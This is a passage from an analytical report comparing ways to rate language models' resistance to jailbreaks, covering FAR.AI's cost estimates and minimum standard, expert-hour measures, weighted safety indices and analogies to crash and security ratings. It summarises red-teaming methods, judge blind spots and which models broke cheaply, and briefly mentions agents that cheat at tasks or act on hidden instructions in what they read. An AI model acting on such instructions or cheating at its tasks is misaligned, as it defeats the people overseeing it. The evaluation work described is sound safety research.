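The estimated cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is "over $14,200" in every area by both methods. FAR.AI recalculated the estimates with different thresholds and sample sizes, and the order of the models stayed the same. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

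The dollar amounts are much less stable than the order. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest area, at $24, which is the average cost per jailbreak. The estimate for a first cyber jailbreak is $206, or $954 without the screen, so three defensible methods give costs that differ by up to a factor of 40. Which area is weakest also depends on the method. Cyber is Grok's cheapest area to break by average cost, but by the estimate for a first jailbreak it is the most expensive of the four areas where FAR.AI found any, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, which only the first-jailbreak estimate takes into account.

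A single price for the whole model also hides differences between areas. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of developing a jailbreak for Grok that is universal in at least one area, although FAR.AI's announcement said the attack drew out harmful information in every area. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the expert's candidates. For someone worried mainly about biological weapons, these estimates show no difference between Grok and Claude. The older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so its developer had apparently fixed a serious weakness. But in the random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3.

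Because the judge misses some successful attacks, a jailbreak can be recorded below the 75 percent threshold when its true success rate is above it. At the judge's overall error rates, a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests would be recorded at about 69 percent, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would be recorded at about 67 percent. The judge still recorded ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, which would be very unlikely if it always missed a third of successes, so its error rate must vary. Even so, the clean results in biology are weaker evidence than those for Claude and GPT in cyber, where the judge missed far fewer successes. The testers found similar miss rates for Gemini and Grok, but could not measure one for the Claude and GPT models because human labellers found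 no successful attacks on them in their sample.

### What "over $14,000" means

When no candidate succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite result. FAR.AI doesn't claim that any model is unbreakable, so it uses the rule of three and replaces W with about 3. If none of V candidates works, an attacker should expect to try at least V/3 candidates of the same kind, or about 333 when V is 1,000.

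The resulting floor depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. All else being equal, a tester who tried 10,000 candidates without success would report a floor ten times as high for the same model, and one who tried 100 would report a floor a tenth as high. A higher floor can therefore mean that a model is safer or only that someone tested it more thoroughly. The technical report also gives the same floor for all twelve combinations of model and area where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, although the price of an attempt normally differs between models. So the estimates can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

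The floor, V/3, is a lower limit on the average cost of a search, so some lucky attackers will spend less. FAR.AI overstates it by describing it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 percent confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. If the average cost were exactly $14,200 and each candidate had the same small chance of working, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500.

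The floor also applies only to attackers who search in this way. FAR.AI fixed its candidates in advance and left out adaptive attacks, which it considers especially effective against the best-protected models but too expensive to run at this scale. An attacker who learns from each refusal might spend more per attempt but need far fewer attempts. The judge assessed only whether the harmful answers were specific, relevant and detailed. Nobody checked whether they were correct, so the price is for an answer that looks useful but may not work.

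Most of these objections do not overturn the comparison between the strongest and weakest models. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold compares Grok's average cost per jailbreak with the lower bound from the other method. If the estimate for a first jailbreak is used for every model, the typical cost across the five areas is $164 for Grok and over $14,200 for Claude and GPT, a ratio of at least 87. The raw counts also show a large gap, since more than three quarters of the expert's 500 candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok and none were for Claude or GPT.

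### A minimum standard instead of a price

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a model either meets or fails. To meet version 1.0, a model's safeguards must prevent every known or easily discovered combination of the listed jailbreak components from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers already defend against with publicly described methods.

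Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in the test.

A fail is more informative than a pass. One confirmed universal jailbreak proves that an attacker can break the model with ordinary tools, and the developer could probably have prevented it, since competitors have stopped similar attacks. A pass shows only that this set of attacks did not work, and FAR.AI says that meeting the standard does not guarantee security. The standard is easier to defend than the price because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost of a jailbreak that nobody has found. But it can't rank the models that pass, and developers may prepare for the listed attacks without becoming much better at resisting others.

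### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead measures effort by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that experts needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The experts eventually broke every system they tested.

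The number of hours experts need to break each system reflects much of what FAR.AI's price leaves out, including adaptive attacks. It is also an actual time instead of a lower bound, as long as the experts keep going until they succeed.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, or about a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The same model could have both figures, because one is for a skilled person who adapts and the other is for a program that tries fixed combinations at random. The program's figure is more relevant to a developer worried about amateurs with a borrowed toolkit, and the expert's figure is more relevant to one worried about a well-organised group.

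However, expert hours are harder to reproduce. Another team might take twice or half as long, and a handful of experts is too few to show how much the time varies. Experts also improve. Davies describes attackers and defenders as developing together, so the time could fall from seven hours to three because people have learned better methods, even if the model hasn't changed. Randomly combined attacks are less realistic, but a tester can run exactly the same set against next year's models.

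Both measures are evidence that more capable models do not necessarily resist attack better. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained less than 10 percent of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and attributes the progress to developers' investment in safeguards. FAR.AI likewise credits the best results in its tests to more than a year of work on layered defences.

### Ratings of newer models

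Developers have since released successors to several of the models FAR.AI tested in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes models from November 2026 and rates each by the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds, separately for chemical and biological weapons. In the chemical test, the chance is 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were equally likely to work, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Gemini. This rating is much simpler than FAR.AI's, and readers need no formula to understand it, but it measures the success of a single attempt, not of a jailbreak that someone can reuse.

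On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests into one score. Four are public tests, and the fifth checks whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests under common attacks (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Unlike the MLCommons grades and FAR.AI's price, the index also measures whether the model answers harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get an Excellent from MLCommons and an unlimited price from FAR.AI, but should do badly on part of this index. As with the Chen score, the drawback is that two models can have the same total because one resists attacks well and the other rarely refuses harmless questions.

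The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposes to grade jailbreaks instead of models. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A jailbreak's grade depends on how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how many kinds of request it works on and how easy it is to use. The grade could help a developer decide how urgently to fix a new jailbreak. It would not rate the model as a whole, since a model whose developer has fixed its one severe jailbreak may be safer than a model with many minor ones still open.

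## Should a deployed model be given a single reliability rating?

People who want a single rating usually argue that it would help buyers compare models. A hospital choosing a chatbot has dozens of candidates, and the developers' safety documents report different quantities in different units. Artificial Analysis scores 56 models in its Safety Index to help users and decision-makers choose between them. Few buyers could run such a comparison themselves.

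A shared measure also replaces the tests that developers choose for themselves. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have usually compared each model's safeguards with its predecessor's. A developer that cuts the success rate of attacks on its model from 40 to 20 percent can truthfully report that the rate has halved, even if a competitor's rate is 2 percent. Readers can compare the two models only if someone tests both in the same way.

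FAR.AI also expects a public ranking to push developers with weak safeguards to improve them. Someone who gets a refusal from one model can try another, so overall security depends heavily on the least secure of the capable models that people can reach. A ranking shows attackers which models are easiest to attack, but they could probably find those models without it, since some of the jailbreak components FAR.AI used take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search.

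The last argument for a single rating is that deployment is a yes-or-no decision. An organisation with twelve measurements has to weigh them against one another to decide, even if it never writes the weights down. A published formula at least lets other people examine the weights and object to them.

An organisation can set a limit for each kind of failure and deploy only a system that meets all of them. This rule still gives a yes or a no, but unlike an average, it doesn't let an excellent result on one measure make up for an unacceptable one on another. The researchers at Princeton University who advised the US government recommend something similar for agents. A single number is more useful afterwards, when the buyer has to choose between systems that have met the limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads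 financial documents, also recommends checking the safety requirements first and then using a score to rank the systems that pass.

### Ratings in other industries

Buyers already rely on simple ratings for cars, security products and industrial safety equipment, but these ratings measure quite different things.

| Rating | What it rates | Does it involve an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Car crash stars | How well a car protects people in set laboratory crashes | No |
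| Common Criteria assurance level | How thoroughly evaluators checked the security claims for one version of a product | Yes, of a stated strength |
| Safety integrity level | How rarely one protective function may fail dangerously | Not in the failure rates |

Crash ratings are the best precedent for a single score. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, combines its frontal, side and rollover results into one overall star rating, with weights of 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. Ratings have also changed what carmakers build. When Europe's Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, the Rover 100 got one star for protecting adults. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it around the end of that year. Within months of those first results, the Volvo S40 earned four stars, which carmakers had complained was impossible.

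Carmakers also design cars to do well on specific tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the driver's front corner hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Passengers were less well protected, but this did not make passenger-side crashes more common, whereas an attacker who learned of a similar gap in a language model would aim for it.

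Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, does take attackers into account. Its best-known rating is a scale of seven assurance levels, where a higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is harder to break. Each certificate covers one version of a product, in a stated configuration, and a list of security claims written in advance. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, and the following August the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in it. The certificate wasn't wrong, because the requirements behind it concerned inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, but few buyers would have guessed that from the level alone.

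Common Criteria evaluators also rate how capable an attacker a product should withstand, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. This rating is close to the effort-to-breach measure that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, and is more useful for language models than the assurance level.

Industrial safety, the field with the most developed failure targets, has one scale for reliability and another for resistance to attack. A safety integrity level applies to one protective function, such as a boiler's shutdown device, and the failure bands given earlier cover worn parts and design faults. For deliberate attacks, engineers use a separate standard, IEC 62443, which defines four security levels by the kind of attacker, from people who cause harm by accident or casually to skilled groups with large resources.

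Aviation has no single reliability number, because its limits on failure depend on how severe the failure is. Researchers at Princeton University take this as evidence that safety-critical industries gave up on a single performance number decades ago. Crash-test star ratings are an exception, but they only help people choose among cars that already meet the legal minimum.

### Do the weights decide the ranking?

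*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a Qatar Computing Research Institute study of 121 models, provides the most detailed evidence on how to weight different areas in an overall rating. Its 46 tests cover nine areas, including jailbreaks, privacy, secure code and needless refusal, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the nine area scores. Newer models have replaced the ones discussed here, but the arithmetic would be the same for them.

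| | Resisting jailbreaks | Privacy | Average of the other seven areas | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 48.4 | 77.0 | 76.3 |

GPT-4o ranks higher than Qwen although it is far easier to jailbreak. With all nine areas weighted equally, jailbreaks make up 11 percent of the total. If their weight rises to just over 14 percent and the other eight areas share the rest equally, Qwen ranks higher.

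Deniz and colleagues ranked the top 15 models with six sets of weights, each meant for a different user, such as a hospital or a company building a coding assistant. The leading model changed in four of the six. On average, 27 percent of pairs of models swapped order between two sets of weights, and GPT-4o's best and worst positions were 13 places apart.

Careful weighting can't remove the problem altogether. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that any weighted average can favour the system that is worse on the most important measure. Let w be the weight of that measure. System A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − w. System B scores slightly less than 1 − w on every measure, so A ranks higher. On the scale used by Deniz and colleagues, a model that complied with every jailbreak but was perfect in the other eight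 areas would score 88.9, higher than the actual leader, GPT-5, which scored 81.8.

Defenders of a single score can reply that buyers care less about exact positions than about broad tiers, which are more stable. Deniz and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of weights and found that models mostly stayed in the same tier, though the order within tiers changed. In some tests even the order hardly changes. *FinTrace* (2026) uses nine metrics to rank 13 models on how well they handle software tools for financial tasks. Leaving out any one metric changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models, and the top three were always the same.

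The difference is probably that *FinTrace* measures capability, and a model that is good at one part of a task tends to be good at the rest. A model that does better on one safety measure often does worse on another. In the data from Deniz and colleagues, models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39, and privacy had little to do with most other areas. A single score loses little information when its components rise and fall together. In Gray Swan's latest results, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol better than Gemini 4 Neon, on chemical misuse, biological misuse and how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Any positive weights on these three measures would put the models in the same order.

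A single rating is also difficult to give because the share of hostile traffic depends on where a model runs. In the earlier example, models X and Y swapped ranks once hostile requests passed about 2.5 percent of traffic, so no single ranking could have been right for every operator. Separate ratings for ordinary and hostile requests would solve most of this problem, because each operator could weight them by its own share of hostile traffic. The result would still depend on how closely the test attacks resemble those the operator will face.

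### Two systems with the same average

An average also hides rare but severe failures. Suppose two email assistants each handle a million requests a year and each fail on 1,000. A minor failure, such as putting a meeting in the wrong calendar, costs $10 to fix. A severe one, such as sending a customer's private files to a stranger, costs $100,000.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 999 | 900 |
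| Severe failures | 1 | 100 |
| Reliability | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cost of failures | $110,000 | $10 million |

B has a hundred times as many severe failures as A and does about 91 times as much damage, but a rating based on the failure rate would be the same for both. The Princeton safety score, which counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, is nearly the same for both. If every failure here counts as a violation, A scores 0.99975 and B scores 0.99968.

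An evaluator could instead rate the assistants by expected harm, a single number that would clearly favour A. This works for one operator who knows how much harm each failure would do. It is harder for a public rating, because a leaked file could ruin a law firm but barely matter to a recipe website.

Reporting severe failures separately helps only if the test is large enough to find them. B fails severely once in 10,000 requests, so a test with 1,200 requests, the size of the MLCommons set, has an 11 percent chance of catching at least one such failure. A 95 percent chance would require about 30,000 requests. Testers can reduce that number by concentrating on requests where a severe failure is possible, such as those that involve private files.

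Systems with equal scores can differ in other ways too. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing models that advise operators of industrial equipment, gives the example of one system that is overconfident when its data is poor and another that often chooses an acceptable but less useful action. This difference would matter to an engineer when a sensor fails, because the system would then be working from poor data.

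### Updates, new attacks and training to the test

A rating describes a system on the day of the test, and one update can make that rating too high in some areas and too low in others. According to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 two weeks apart. A buyer relying on the older result would have missed the improvement in biology and any new weaknesses in the other four areas.

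A new attack can make a rating obsolete even when the model stays the same. Goel and colleagues want organisations to retest whenever the developer updates the model, people start using it for something new, or a new class of attack appears. They describe their benchmark as a tool for continuous monitoring rather than a final score.

These objections also apply to a fifty-page evaluation, which goes out of date just as quickly. A single automated score may even be easier to keep current. Artificial Analysis maintains a live version of its index, and Gray Swan dates its results and publishes a log of changes. The particular danger of a short rating is that people copy it into brochures and contracts without its date.

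The objection that developers might train to the test is harder to answer. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that organisations could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early. Evaluators usually respond by hiding part of the test. MLCommons gives developers a practice set of prompts and uses a secret official set for its safety grades. Goel and colleagues, however, took the prompts for the draft jailbreak test from the practice set. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it means outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair.

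Training a model to pass a reliability test can be useful. If developers block every attack that an amateur can copy from a forum, amateurs will do less harm, even if the developers only wanted a better rating. But this training may not protect the model much against other attacks. For jailbreaks, Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories within the same test, a larger gap than in any other area, and resistance to one style of attack was a poor guide to resistance to another.

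### Which system does the rating describe?

A rating of the model alone may be too low for a product whose filters stop most harmful answers, or too high for one whose tools give an attacker more to exploit.

Evaluators differ on which parts of a deployed system they test. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services but runs open models without any safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. Deniz and colleagues leave content filters on because users encounter them. FAR.AI sends requests directly to each company's service, with whatever protections that includes, but gives the models no tools and does not run them as agents.

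Each choice suits a different reader. An official worried about people downloading an open model should look at the result without filters, since a downloader can remove them. A bank that runs the same model behind its own filters needs a test of the whole system, and the public rating may lead it to reject a safe product. For an agent that reads email and makes payments, none of these ratings is enough, because they measure little of how it handles hidden instructions in the material it reads.

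Rating systems instead of models is feasible for a few widely used chatbots. But thousands of companies build products on the same models, and each can change its instructions and filters at any time. An outside evaluator could test only a small fraction of these products, so most operators would have to do the final test themselves.

### Princeton's combined score

Rabanser and colleagues accept an average for some aspects of reliability and refuse it for safety. Their overall score for an AI agent is

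R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency and robustness are themselves averages of the metrics in their groups, and predictability is the Brier score alone.

The overall reliability score, R, is the average of an agent's consistency, predictability and robustness scores. It excludes safety because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.90 for robustness, so R is 0.80. It also commits a severe violation on 1 percent of its tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Including safety with equal weight would raise its overall score to 0.8475. An agent with the same three scores and no violations would get 0.85, only 0.0025 more.

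Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for a worse safety score. Princeton University's methodology page gives a second reason for the separation, that the safety score measures rule violations while the other three dimensions measure how reliably an agent does its task. This reason is less convincing, because an agent that breaks a rule has also failed to perform as required, which is a reliability failure by the engineering definition.

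The constraint requires a threshold, which Rabanser and colleagues leave to the organisation deploying the agent. Their average can also hide a serious failure, a problem they avoid in the case of safety. An agent that copes perfectly with faults and new data formats but loses 60 percent of its accuracy when users reword their requests still gets 0.80 for robustness. They advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their purpose, and they let users change the weights. Someone using an agent for creative work, for example, might not care whether it takes the same steps each time.

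### Other compromises

Evaluators have tried several ways to keep a rating short without hiding the failures that matter most.

MLCommons publishes an overall safety grade and a separate grade for each hazard, so a children's charity and a chemical company can use the same report to check different hazards. Gray Swan also reports each hazard separately. Separate grades are less precise than an overall grade because each depends on fewer requests. If a test divides 1,200 requests equally among twelve hazards, a perfect result on one hazard shows only that its failure rate is below 3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for a perfect result on the whole set.

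*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) scores systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions and reports all eight. Users may calculate a weighted average, but they must declare and justify the weights before they see the scores, so that nobody can choose weights to favour a particular product. Some failures override the usual scoring. A system that takes unsafe actions at least 20 percent of the time gets 0 for safety, however well it does on other safety tests. Assistant B, with one severe failure in 10,000 requests, would be far below this very lenient limit.

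*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assembling evidence under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Users can score each test question by the model's average score across different conditions or by its worst score. If the replies score 90, 90, 90 and 10, the average is 70 and the worst is 10. With either method, the tool then averages the scores for all the questions, so one terrible result among hundreds has little effect on the overall score.

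The same tool can lower the rating of a more capable model. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight given to capability, the rating is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

With s = 90 and w = 0.5, a model with a capability of 20 scores about 85, and one with a capability of 60 scores 60. It makes sense to score the more capable model lower, because its harmful answers are likely to be more useful to an attacker. But a reader who sees only the final scores could conclude that the more capable model gives harmful answers more often.

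FAR.AI's minimum standard is pass-or-fail, so it involves no weighting and suits a yes-or-no decision well. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report argues that setting a minimum is much easier than saying exactly how secure a model should be. A pass still provides little assurance against an attacker who adapts.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that giving its component tests equal weight changed part of its model ranking. It recommends publishing the total alongside the separate results and an analysis of how the total changes under other weights. This gives readers a single number and a way to judge how far to trust it.

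An evaluator could combine several of these ideas in a rating that states its scope, the attacker's budget and an expiry date, much as a Common Criteria certificate names a version and a configuration. An invented example is: "Chemical weapons requests, text only, company's own service with filters on, tested 3 November 2026. No universal jailbreak in 1,000 fixed attacks costing $14,000. Adaptive attacks not tested. Expires after six months or at the next change to the model or its filters." This is short enough for a purchasing form, and a buyer can quickly see whether it applies to their case. Gray Swan's results come closest to this format. They include the hazard, the model, the date and the number of attempts, but not how much an attacker would have to spend.

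### Have ratings changed anything?

As of early December 2026, there is little public evidence that ratings of language models have changed what organisations buy, what regulators require or how developers behave. FAR.AI has proposed that governments make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts.

Governments can set conditions when they buy language models. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to include two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, in new contracts for language models (described in Department of Energy, 2026). Neither principle concerns resistance to attack, but an administration could add a security rating to contracts in the same way.

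The evidence on developers is no stronger. Grok 4.5 was already available when FAR.AI published its ranking on 29 July, so the publicity can't have caused its improvement in biology. FAR.AI also gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix weaknesses.

Companies receive ratings too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine developers in its summer 2026 AI Safety Index. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Such grades may embarrass a company into changing its policies, but they can't help a buyer choose between two models from the same developer.

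These ratings are all recent. Euro NCAP's effect was easy to see because the Rover 100's sales fell soon after its result was published. For language models, a comparable sign would be a public contract that cites a rating, or a successor to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro that passes the standard its predecessor failed. Even then, someone would have to show that the developer was responding to the rating rather than to its own tests or a lawsuit.
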